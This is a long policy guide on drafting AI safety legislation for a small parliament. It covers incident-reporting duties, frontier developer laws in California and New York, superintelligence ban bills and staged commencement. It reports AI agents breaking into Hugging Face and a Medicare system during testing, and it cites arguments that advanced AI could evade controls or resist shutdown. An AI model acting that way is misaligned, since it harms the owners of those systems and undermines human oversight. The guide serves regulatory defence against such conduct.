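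Defining an incident is the hardest part. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An agent that breaks into a foreign health portal and hurts nobody would probably not count as an incident.

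*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the similar definition in California's SB 53 did not cover the intrusion in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to widen the law so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security.

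Companies and employees who make reports need different protections. Companies fear that a report will be used against them, so both states keep reports out of public records. Employees fear for their jobs, and SB 53 extended whistleblower protection to them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### A draft for the hypothetical parliament

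A country without frontier developers needs a wider duty than California's, because most of its incidents will happen at banks, ministries and hospitals.

1. Who reports: any organisation that uses an AI system in the country to provide public services, banking, electricity, health care or communications, and any company whose AI system caused the incident, wherever the company is based.
2. What they report: any event, in testing or in use, in which an AI system (a) causes death or serious injury; (b) stops an essential service for more than four hours; (c) enters, copies from or changes a computer system without its owner's permission; (d) disables or evades a control meant to limit it, outside a test designed to provoke this; (e) makes wrong decisions about 500 or more people in a year, beyond the error rate that the operator recorded before using it; or (f) would have done (a) or (b) if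 nobody had stepped in.
3. When: within 24 hours if lives are at risk or the event is continuing, and otherwise within 72 hours. Time runs from the moment when anyone responsible for the system has good reason to suspect an incident.
4. To whom: the emergency line of the national cybersecurity team, which tells the affected organisation and its regulator within 24 hours.
5. First report: the date, a plain description, the systems affected and a person to call. It may be incomplete. A full report follows within 30 days.
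6. Protection for organisations: regulators may not use an honest report made on time as evidence for a fine against the organisation that made it, unless someone died or suffered serious injury. They may use evidence they find for themselves.
7. Protection for staff: an employer may not dismiss, demote or sue anyone for reporting in good faith, and a contract term that forbids reporting has no effect.
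8. Foreign companies: any foreign company that has a state contract or more than 50,000 users in the country names a contact who answers day and night, and an address in the country where a court can deliver documents.
9. Penalty: an organisation that fails to report pays up to 2% of its yearly revenue in the country.
10. Parliament: each year the cybersecurity team publishes the number of incidents of each kind and the average delay in reporting them. After two years the committee reviews the list in clause 2.

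Clause 2 covers testing because the Medicare breach happened in a test. Under this draft, OpenAI would have had to report that breach by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it sent its email.

The threshold in clause 2(e) keeps the cybersecurity team from being overwhelmed by reports. Suppose 60 organisations report two incidents a year each, and each report takes the team four hours. The work would take 480 hours a year, about a third of a full-time post. If every wrong decision had to be reported, the benefits software alone would produce 4,950 reports a year and take up more than 13 posts. With the threshold, if the software's error rate doubled, about 20 more people a day would receive wrong decisions, and the increase would become reportable after 25 working days, provided that someone was counting the errors. If an operator never recorded an error rate, its baseline should be zero,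 which gives it a reason to test software before buying it.

Clause 8 is based on a bill introduced in South Korea in March 2026. IPU reports that the bill would make foreign AI providers designate a domestic representative, so that the authorities can enforce the rules and harmed users get a timely response. A court or committee can summon the representative. A company might leave a small market if it had to pay for a full office there, so the draft requires only a contact and an address, which a local law firm can provide. New York similarly requires large developers to name three contacts.

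The penalty in clause 9 is hard to collect from a company with no money in the country. The government can still put pressure on such a company through state contracts and by publishing its name, a power that Japan's government has had since 2025.

### Safety plans and licences for frontier developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire independent auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by size and not by how people used them. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the new bill dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

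California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, update it yearly, and, with each new frontier model, release a report summarising their risk assessments. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* gives the details.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version is closer to California's law and uses the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have been able to register since November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that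 also takes effect in 2027.

The fines are small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The requirement that large developers follow their own published plans is more useful, because it makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Disclosure has a limit, though, since a company can publish a weak plan and follow it.

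Licensing deals with that limit because a developer has to satisfy the state before it can go ahead. New York's registration system comes close. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, and the large developers together pay the office's costs. But the statement covers ownership and contacts, and nobody has to approve a model as safe. Licensing needs officials who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and the hypothetical country has none.

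A small country's parliament can still benefit from laws passed elsewhere. It could require any company that supplies a frontier model in the country to give the government the same safety documents and incident reports that it gives to any other government. The added cost should be small because the company has already written them. The company may object that they are confidential, and the government would have to promise the same secrecy as California or New York. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have consequences around the world, and this requirement is one way for a small country to benefit from them.

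### Japan, Canada, Brazil and Kenya

| Country | Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government act, proposed February 2025 | In force since June 2025 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed June 2022 | Died in January 2025 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338, proposed in 2023 | Passed by the Senate, waiting in the Chamber |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, proposed in 2026 | Senate committee has advised against it |

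Japan's AI act passed both chambers in about three months, partly because it requires little of companies. It lets the government investigate misuse of AI, name the companies involved and recommend corrections, but it sets no fines. For years before that, the government had relied on voluntary guidelines because it didn't want to discourage innovation or foreign investment.

Canada's act was part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the country's privacy law. The bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and the privacy reform was lost along with the AI rules. The IPU's tracker still lists the bill as under discussion, which is a reason to check a precedent with the parliament concerned before quoting it in a debate.

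Brazil has tried both a short bill and a long one. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed a nine-article bill by 413 votes to 15, according to O Povo's *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta tecnologia de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). The bill was mostly principles, and the law professor Juliano Maranhão warned that judges around the country would fill in the details differently. The Senate then started over with a draft by a commission of jurists, which became the longer Bill 2338.

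Senators held 14 hearings and received 198 amendments, and the rapporteur accepted 84 of them in whole or in part. Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024) reports that the bill's seventh version took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. That version also made developers' own preliminary risk assessment optional, except for generative and general-purpose systems. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

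In May 2026 the Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, expected the committee's report on Brazil's AI bill on 9 June and a vote within the year, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. The committee had still not reported by 5 November. The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) adds that the Chamber had attached about 40 other bills to the AI bill, and that any change would send it back to the Senate. Most of the bill would apply only 730 days after publication, so even if the Chamber passed it unchanged this month, most of it would take effect in December 2028, more than five years after its introduction.

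A narrower Brazilian bill has moved faster. In September 2025 the government proposed special competition rules for the largest digital platforms, and the Chamber passed them on 3 December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). The bill would create a unit inside the existing competition authority, but it still has to pass the Senate.

Kenya's National Assembly adopted a motion in June 2025 asking the government for a regulatory framework on AI. Senator Karen Nyamu then introduced her own bill in the Senate while the ICT ministry was still consulting on a national policy. Orembo (2026), in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, thought the bill risked getting ahead of the policy it should be based on. The bill would have required registration and yearly assessments for high-risk systems, which included most uses in health,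 education and banking. Penalties would have included fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, and two years in prison for some offences.

In October the Kenyan Senate's ICT committee rejected the AI bill, fearing that the penalties and paperwork would drive local start-ups out of the market (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wanted a national policy first. The full Senate had the second reading on its agenda for 26 November but had not published an outcome by 1 December (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Ngugi points out that rejecting the bill leaves open the gap it was meant to fill.

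### One small act or one large one

Small acts are quicker to pass, and a mistake in one does less damage. About three months passed between the votes in Jamaica's two chambers, and Japan took about as long to pass its whole act. Small acts also let members learn. According to SB 53's preamble, smaller developers may need legislation later, and New York's office must suggest improvements to the RAISE Act every year.

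A large act is less likely to leave gaps, and SB 53's failure over Hugging Face shows how much a gap can matter. Supporters of large acts also argue that lobbyists find them harder to weaken. If a parliament considers five small acts in turn, companies can concentrate on stopping the one they dislike most. In a single act, parties can trade concessions, as Brazil's senators did when the opposition got social media algorithms taken off the high-risk list and the government's side kept copyright protection in the bill.

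The same trade shows that lobbying works on large acts too. A large act can also fail as a whole. Suppose a bill has five disputed parts, each with an 80% chance of getting through. If the bill passes only when all five do, its chance is about 33% (0.8⁵), while five separate bills would produce four acts on average. The example exaggerates the danger, since the parts are not independent and members can drop one to save the rest.

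Large acts can pass when a government wants them. South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one act in December 2024, and Kazakhstan passed a comprehensive law in October 2025. Japan's success and Kenya's trouble may therefore have depended as much on who sponsored the bill as on its length. The hypothetical parliament should still pass small acts, because its four researchers can check a ten-clause bill line by line but not a hundred-clause one. These acts should share the same definitions so that a later parliament can combine them.

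### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The argument for waiting is that early laws tend to address the wrong problem. California's legislators defined an incident before anyone had seen an AI agent break into another company, and their definition doesn't cover it. Rules about technical methods become outdated even faster. In a country with few technology firms, a poorly targeted law may also do more damage than the harm it was meant to prevent, as the Kenyan committee feared.

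Those who want to act early reply that passing a law takes a year or more, so a parliament that starts after a disaster will be late for the next one too. Companies also resist a rule more strongly once they have built a business that breaks it. Waiting for a perfect policy has risks too: Kenya votes in 2027, and faked videos of officials are already circulating there.

The two sides can agree on more than they expect, because some laws produce the evidence needed to decide on others. A reporting duty costs little, and parliament can repeal it without wasting anybody's investment. If two years of reports show mostly fraud, parliament should strengthen the fraud rules. If they show AI agents evading controls, it has grounds for much stricter measures. For harms that give no warning, such as an engineered pandemic, parliament has to act on expert judgement and should not delay the emergency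 plan until the first report.

### Proposals to ban superintelligent AI

Some legislators want to go further and ban the most dangerous AI systems before anyone builds them. In the UK, Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban systems able to seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems, create criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that US senator Bernie Sanders planned a similar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

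Sobel argues that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. It could improve and copy itself and resist being switched off, so a country that allowed one to be built could lose control of its own infrastructure. If he is right, fines and incident reports come too late, and the only effective law is one that applies before the system exists. A ban also spares officials from judging whether a particular system is safe, which they could easily get wrong.

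The hardest objection is that the bill defines the systems it bans by what they could do, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. The law therefore has to restrict earlier steps, and a rule strict enough to work might also stop useful medical research. Opponents add that a ban in one country moves the work to another, possibly one that is less careful about safety. Supporters can answer that the bill includes a duty to seek an international agreement for this reason, although states would still need a way to check that others were complying.

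Neither bill is likely to become law. In the UK, private members' bills rarely pass. For the US bill, Pinsent Masons cited the Trump administration's support for AI development and the Republican majority in Congress as obstacles. Republicans lose that majority in January 2027, but the president can still veto a bill.

In a country without frontier developers, a ban would stop nothing today, so it would meet little resistance. The ban could matter if a developer later looked for cheap electricity and loose rules. A motion is a better first step because it takes one debate and can ask the foreign minister to support an international agreement and report back within six months. The motion would commit the country to the part of Sobel's bill that works only if many states take part.

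### Voluntary commitments instead of a law

A government can also ask companies for voluntary commitments, which takes weeks and needs no vote. Several frontier developers published safety plans before any law required them. Commitments also let a ministry test whether a rule, such as a 72-hour deadline, is workable before parliament writes it into law.

But a company can change a promise that becomes inconvenient, and the companies that make promises are usually not the ones that regulators worry about most. New York's legislators gave another reason for legislating in the preamble to the RAISE Act, which says that some developers were not giving the public consistent and sufficient information. A parliament that accepts commitments should get them in writing, addressed to its own country, with an end date about 18 months away. The minister then has to report which companies kept them, and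 the draft law should be ready in case they didn't.

### The minimum version

The smallest workable package is one bill of about three pages. It contains the sentence on faked recordings and clauses 1 to 7 of the reporting duty, with the duty limited to ministries, banks, hospitals and the grid operator. It creates no new body. A drafter needs about six weeks, and the bill can pass within a year. If a cybersecurity bill is already being prepared, members can add the reporting clauses to it instead. Jamaica's government, for example, is preparing one that will include incident reporting, with drafting instructions due by month six and proposals to Cabinet between months nine and twelve, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Government to Develop New Cybersecurity Law* (2026).

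The government has to support the bill, or at least not oppose it. The cybersecurity team needs its on-call rota before the reporting duty begins. A report that nobody reads is worse than none, because the company can say it told the state. The drafter should test the text before the final vote on ten real incidents from other countries, including the Hugging Face intrusion. If the bill would have missed more than two, the committee should change the definition.

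## Bringing an AI law into force in stages

In the hypothetical parliament's bill, the offence of sending a faked recording could take effect immediately, but the duty to report incidents cannot start until the cybersecurity team has staff on duty to receive reports. One act can contain both if its parts take effect on different dates. Writing the clauses for this adds about a week to the drafting. The stages then run for two or three years, so bringing the law into force is medium-term work even when the act passes quickly.

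### Seven ways to spread an act over time

| Device | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate commencement dates | Each part starts on its own day | The day may come before the regulator is ready |
| Secondary legislation | The act sets a duty and ministers write the details later | The details may come late or weaken the duty |
| Grace period for fines | The duty binds at once, but fines start later | Companies may treat the first fine as the real start |
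| Supervised pilot | A few organisations try a system or a rule while the regulator watches | Each pilot takes up scarce staff |
| Event trigger | A part starts when something happens, such as the publication of standards | Whoever controls the event controls the start |
| Review clause | Somebody must report on the act by a set date | Nobody has to act on the report |
| Sunset clause | A rule or power ends unless parliament renews it | A busy parliament may let a useful rule lapse |

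Many acts let a minister choose the start date, and the minister may never do so. The UK's Easter Act of 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, had still not come into force almost a century later. An AI act should set a latest start date for each of its parts.

EU law calls supervised pilots "regulatory sandboxes". Every EU country must have one by 2 August 2027, a later deadline than the EU first set, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Sandboxes suit regulators with staff to spare. An authority with two technical employees would do better to test the new duties on one ministry before they apply to everyone else.

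Sunset clauses work better on powers than on duties. If a duty to test medical software ends automatically after five years, its opponents only have to keep its renewal off parliament's agenda. A minister whose power to rewrite the rules is about to expire has to ask parliament to extend it.

### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of bringing an AI law into force in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions were due to begin applying over the next three years.

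| Part of the act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
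| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new dates come from an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on high-risk uses would have begun. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that much of the act already applies, so "postponement" describes only part of what happened. Because the act set separate dates for different rules, problems with the high-risk rules did not delay the bans or the duties on general-purpose models.

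### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year halt to parts of the act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They called the rules unclear and overlapping. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that several EU governments also wanted a pause. The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman told journalists "There is no stop the clock" and pointed to the deadlines in the law, according to a European Commission transcript.

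Less than five months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission thought that starting on time would raise costs without good reason. It expected its whole package of changes, including the delay, to save between €297 million and €433 million. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) adds that the changes followed sustained pressure from industry.

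The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported simpler procedures but worried about the delay because AI was changing so fast. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and to make any delay short. The final law partly met these requests. Most transparency duties started on time, and existing systems got four more months to mark AI-made content, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

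Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, because the EU has left those demands largely in place, the delay only buys time.

The late standards were a problem because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. But public authorities also caused much of the delay. EU countries were due to name their supervisors by August 2025, and many missed that date, so the people the duties protect had to wait longer for that protection.

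### A fixed date or a trigger

The Commission had proposed that the duties on high-risk uses begin six months after it decided that standards or other guidance were ready, and those on products twelve months after. If it never made that decision, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Members of the European Parliament kept those last dates and removed the trigger, to provide predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament backed the fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support had fallen by the final vote in June. Parliament's *AI Act* press release records 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions, up from 23 abstentions in March.

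If standards had been ready on 1 January 2027, the trigger would have started the duties on high-risk uses in July 2027, five months earlier than the fixed date in the final law. But fixed dates let companies know their deadline and avoid disputes over whether a draft standard counts as ready.

A trigger also gives whoever controls the event the power to delay the law. Companies help to write technical standards, so those that want a later start could slow the work down. If the trigger is "the regulator has hired its staff", a finance minister can hold up the act by refusing to fund the hiring. Parliaments that use a trigger should also set a latest start date, as the Commission did, since without one the duties may never start.

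### Systems that are already in use

An act also has to deal with systems sold before it takes effect. Under the EU's rules, a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030. The delay therefore gave companies 16 more months to start selling high-risk systems under the old rules. The exemption may also discourage a company from improving an old system, because a big enough improvement would bring the system under the act.

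Viet Nam chose a simpler rule in its AI law, which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The authorities can halt a system that threatens serious harm before its deadline. The longer deadline is reasonable for hospitals and banks, even though their mistakes do the most damage, because their systems are hard to replace quickly and the most dangerous ones can be halted. The hypothetical parliament should copy this approach, because an old system with no deadline can stay in use for decades.

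### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry responsible announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

A grace period is fair to small firms that are still learning the rules. But Korea's is a ministry's promise rather than part of the act, so the ministry can extend it without asking the National Assembly. The EU put its grace period for general-purpose models into the law, with fines from 2 August 2026, and the delay to the high-risk rules did not change that date. A parliament that wants a grace period should set its end date in the act and exclude anyone who hides an incident.

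### Colorado's delays

In the US state of Colorado, a delay ended in a different law. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group of legislators and officials then sought a compromise.

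In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's AI act, the US Justice Department joined on its side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. LawFuel describes the order as granting a joint motion, so the state had apparently agreed to wait. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The original act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

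Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that supporters of the replacement feared the first act would drive technology companies out of the state. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement removes many safety and testing requirements. Both sides may be right. The two postponements delayed the start by 11 months in total, less than the EU's delay for high-risk uses, but people in Colorado lost most of the act's content. The dispute also delayed the whole act, because all of it had the same start date.

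### Delegated powers

Changing secondary legislation is much faster than passing a new act. Suppose landlords start using AI agents to choose tenants, and the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention housing. A ministry could draft a new rule in a month, take comments for six weeks and give parliament six weeks to vote, four months in all. An amending act would take 15 months if drafting took six and parliament took nine.

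The objection is that the important choices may then happen in a ministry, where lobbyists find it easier to be heard than voters do. Ministers can also use such powers to narrow an act. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where other product-safety laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and may then limit the act's duties there. The overall level of protection must not fall, but the Commission is the first to judge whether it would.

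Italy's parliament delegated more in its AI law, which took effect on 10 October 2025 and gave the government twelve months to write decrees adapting national law to the EU's AI Act. Italy's constitution allows such delegation only for a limited time, on defined subjects and under principles that parliament sets. Parliamentary committees give an opinion on each draft decree, but the government can go ahead without their agreement. Much of the AI law that affects Italian companies and citizens will therefore be in decrees that the full chambers never vote on.

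The EU has stronger safeguards. Its AI regulation gives the Commission most of its rule-making powers for five years at a time. Each rule takes effect only after three months, or six if the Parliament or the Council asks, and either of them can block it. Either can also revoke the powers at any time, although rules already in force remain. Renewal is the weak point, because the powers continue for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

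The hypothetical parliament could write four safeguards into its act:

- **Affirmative votes.** A rule that adds or removes a high-risk use takes effect only if the house votes for it. For purely technical rules, silence for six weeks is enough.
- **A time limit.** The power to make rules ends after four years unless the house renews it.
- **Published drafts.** The ministry publishes each draft six weeks before it goes to the house, with a list of the companies and groups it met.
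- **Limits on content.** Rules can't create crimes, raise the maximum fine or postpone a start date.

Parliament should not have to vote on every set of rules. If a ministry made 12 sets a year and each took a researcher two days to check, checking them would take 24 days, more than a tenth of one researcher's working year. Members would soon approve the rules without reading them. The four-year limit could also let a useful power lapse while parliament is busy with other matters, so the clerk should put the renewal on the agenda nine months before the limit expires.

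### A timetable for the hypothetical parliament

The timetable below covers the reporting duty and a few duties on high-risk uses, such as testing a system before using it. Parliament could put them in one act or in two short ones with the same definitions. Months count from passage. The regulator is the data protection authority.

| Month | What starts | Test beforehand | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
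| 0 | The offence on faked recordings, and the powers to hire staff and draft rules | The finance ministry has costed the new posts in writing | The final vote waits |
| 6 | Incident reporting, without fines | In month 4, someone answers a practice report at night within an hour | Reporting starts, and reports go to the police emergency desk |
| 12 | Fines for not reporting, and the regulator's first report | In month 10, the committee has a draft with staff and incident numbers | The minister explains to the house, and the audit office writes the report by month 15 |
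| 24 | Duties on high-risk uses | In month 18, four of five technical posts are full and the guidance is final | The duties start, and a one-page checklist in the act replaces the guidance |
| 36 | Review of the act | In month 33, the reviewer has all the data | Ministers can make no new rules until the review is out |

Five is the number of posts the authority's existing duties need, so the committee should recalculate it with the new duties included.

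Failing a test after month 0 does not postpone any duty. If it did, a ministry that disliked the act could stop it by not hiring anyone. Only the full house can postpone duties, once and for no more than six months, so the duties on high-risk uses begin by month 30. The house must vote on any postponement by month 20, to spare companies the uncertainty that European companies faced in the last week of July 2026.

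A bank could fairly complain about having to obey rules that an understaffed regulator can't explain. The one-page checklist partly addresses this. The bank would use it to state who tested the system, on how many cases, how often it was wrong, who can overrule it and how to switch it off. The regulator couldn't fine a bank that had answered honestly. One page isn't enough for a medical device, though, so medical devices should stay under the health regulator's own rules.

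Between months 12 and 18, the regulator can try out the duties on the benefits software. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, staff need to check about 460 randomly chosen claims. At 15 claims a day, this would take one person about 31 working days, or two people about three weeks. If the welfare ministry can't manage that, a small clinic won't be able to either, and the regulator has time to simplify the duty.

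A review three years after the act passes falls within the same five-year legislative term only if the act passes in the first two years. The act should name the audit office as the reviewer, because a committee can be dissolved at an election.

### Checking whether the act worked

Members still have to act on the report that a review clause produces. In post-legislative scrutiny, the committee considers the report, questions the people who carried out the act and those it was meant to protect, and decides whether to keep, change or repeal each part. This takes about three hearings and a month of a researcher's time.

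The EU's act requires regular reviews of its list of bans. Apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people have spread since the act passed, and in 2026 legislators added a ninth ban to deal with them. The same law also delayed the high-risk duties, so members who reopen an act to strengthen it should expect others to try to weaken it.

The committee should agree on what to measure before month 6, because nobody can reconstruct a starting point afterwards. Useful measures include:

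- how many of the rules the act required now exist, and how late each one was
- how many hours passed between the first suspicion of an incident and the report
- how many high-risk systems have a recorded error rate, and whether it has fallen
- what compliance cost five small organisations
- which serious incidents the act failed to cover.

The number of incident reports is the easiest measure to misread, because it rises both when harm grows and when people report more honestly. A second, independent count helps to separate the two causes. Suppose the cybersecurity team receives 60 reports in the first year. The audit office searches the logs of some ministries and banks and finds 40 incidents, 16 of which had been reported. Operators apparently reported 40% of incidents, so the real total was about 150 (60 ÷ 0.4).

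In the second year the team receives 90 reports, which include 30 of the 40 incidents that auditors find. The reporting rate is therefore 75%, and the estimated total is 120 incidents. Reports have risen by half since the first year, although the estimated number of incidents has fallen by a fifth. The estimates are probably too low, because operators are most likely to report the incidents that auditors can easily find. The comparison between years is more reliable if auditors search the same way each time.

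### Signs that the stages are slipping

The easiest failure to predict is a stage taking effect with no regulator ready to enforce it. If the authority has not advertised its posts a year before a stage begins, it probably won't have trained staff in time. The committee should ask every three months how many posts are filled, and should not count those still being recruited for.

Standards can also arrive late. A parliament outside the large blocs usually borrows international standards and can't speed them up, so the act's fallback checklist has to be ready from the first day. The EU's amendments set deadlines for some of the missing help, such as 1 August 2027 for one set of guidelines, but they don't cover what happens if the standards are late again.

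It is hard to tell a useful delay from one that will become permanent. A government that postpones a duty should list the unfinished work, who will do it and by when. If it asks for more time again for the same reasons, legislators should refuse. They should also compare the duty before and after each delay, since Colorado's AI law lost most of its testing rules while it was being postponed.

Repeated delays also encourage companies to put off compliance. Legal 500 advises businesses not to plan on another extension of the EU's dates. But the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 and then proposed one that November, so companies that had waited were better off than those that had spent money preparing on time.

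Before voting on a delay, members should ask how it will harm the people the act protects. The benefits software wrongly flags 4,950 honest claimants a year. If the duty to test it would halve that number, a 16-month delay would mean 3,300 more people are wrongly flagged. The ministry should have to give a figure like this alongside its estimate of what companies will save.

### The minimum version

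The simplest workable version adds one page to the act, which a drafter can write in a day or two. The page sets a fixed start date for each part, requires a vote of the full house to change any of these dates, and assigns the audit office to review the act after three years. It has no triggers, pilots or delegated powers. Any technical detail the act needs goes in a short schedule at the end, which parliament amends as needed.

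This version suits a short act such as the three-page bill on faked recordings and incident reports. A longer act with duties on many kinds of system would go out of date too quickly without some delegated powers. The clerk has to test the emergency line two months before the reporting duty starts and tell the committee the result. The audit office must have access to the incident reports, including the confidential ones. The committee must book a hearing on the review before it is written, so that the government knows it will have to answer for the auditors' findings.

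## A five-year plan for a low-resource parliament

Every measure described so far relies on the same few staff. In the hypothetical parliament, one researcher would do the stocktake, brief the committee, write to suppliers and test the bill, while three colleagues handle all other requests from the 150 members. The plan below fits the minimum version of each measure into one five-year term and takes about a quarter of that researcher's time. It replaces the larger stocktake and the commissioned study in the earlier examples.

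### Five conditions

The committee chair is usually the one who chases ministers for answers. A parliament can't stop a chair from leaving to become a minister, so the plan assigns AI safety to two lead members from opposite sides of the house, and the clerk keeps the list of ministers' promises and dates. If the chair leaves in year three, the committee loses a few weeks but still has its records and a lead member who knows the subject.

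At least one researcher needs protected time. *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme* (Vogel and Punton, 2018) describes a research department in Zimbabwe's parliament whose staff had very little time for independent research and sometimes worked on topics they didn't know. The head of research should agree the protected weeks with the Speaker in writing, because otherwise the researcher will lose them to the next urgent request.

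The government must also be required to reply. *Evidence in African parliaments* (Draman, Titriku and colleagues, 2017) describes a Scottish Parliament protocol that sets out how the government passes information to committees. A small parliament could negotiate a one-page version in the first weeks of a term, when new ministers are still promising openness.

Unreliable internet is the cheapest problem to fix. With a second connection through a mobile network and a folder of downloaded reports, a researcher can keep working through most outages. Reaching the public is harder. In a survey for IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024), 41% of parliaments named citizens' limited internet access as a barrier to taking part online. A committee that wants evidence from benefit claimants should therefore also accept it by telephone and on paper.

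Most of the plan depends on the freedom to publish, because an unanswered letter embarrasses a supplier only if people can read it. If the Speaker must clear every document, the committee can ask once for permission to publish a standard table of questions and replies. If staff or members risk punishment for publishing, the plan is limited to training, budget questions and contract conditions, which can all work without publicity.

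The researcher is the hardest of the five to replace. A parliament that has a good chair but no researcher to spare should use its first year to get one, even part-time or on loan from a university.

### The gap between rich and poor parliaments

A country's income predicted its parliament's digital maturity better than anything else in the 2024 survey. The least mature group included roughly two in three parliaments from the poorest countries and one in two from the next income band, which the survey calls lower-middle-income. Across all countries, 59% of parliaments reported too little money for digital work and 48% too few experienced staff. Andy Williamson, the lead author, saw a widening gap between parliaments with money and those without, according to the IPU's *How the world's parliaments are moving online*. The true gap may be larger than the survey suggests, because parliaments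 too short of staff to complete a long questionnaire are probably missing from the results.

Digital maturity covers things like document systems and websites, so it is only a rough guide to whether members can question a minister about AI. UNDP, which has worked with parliaments in more than 60 countries, reports that they lack the AI literacy and confidence to do so.

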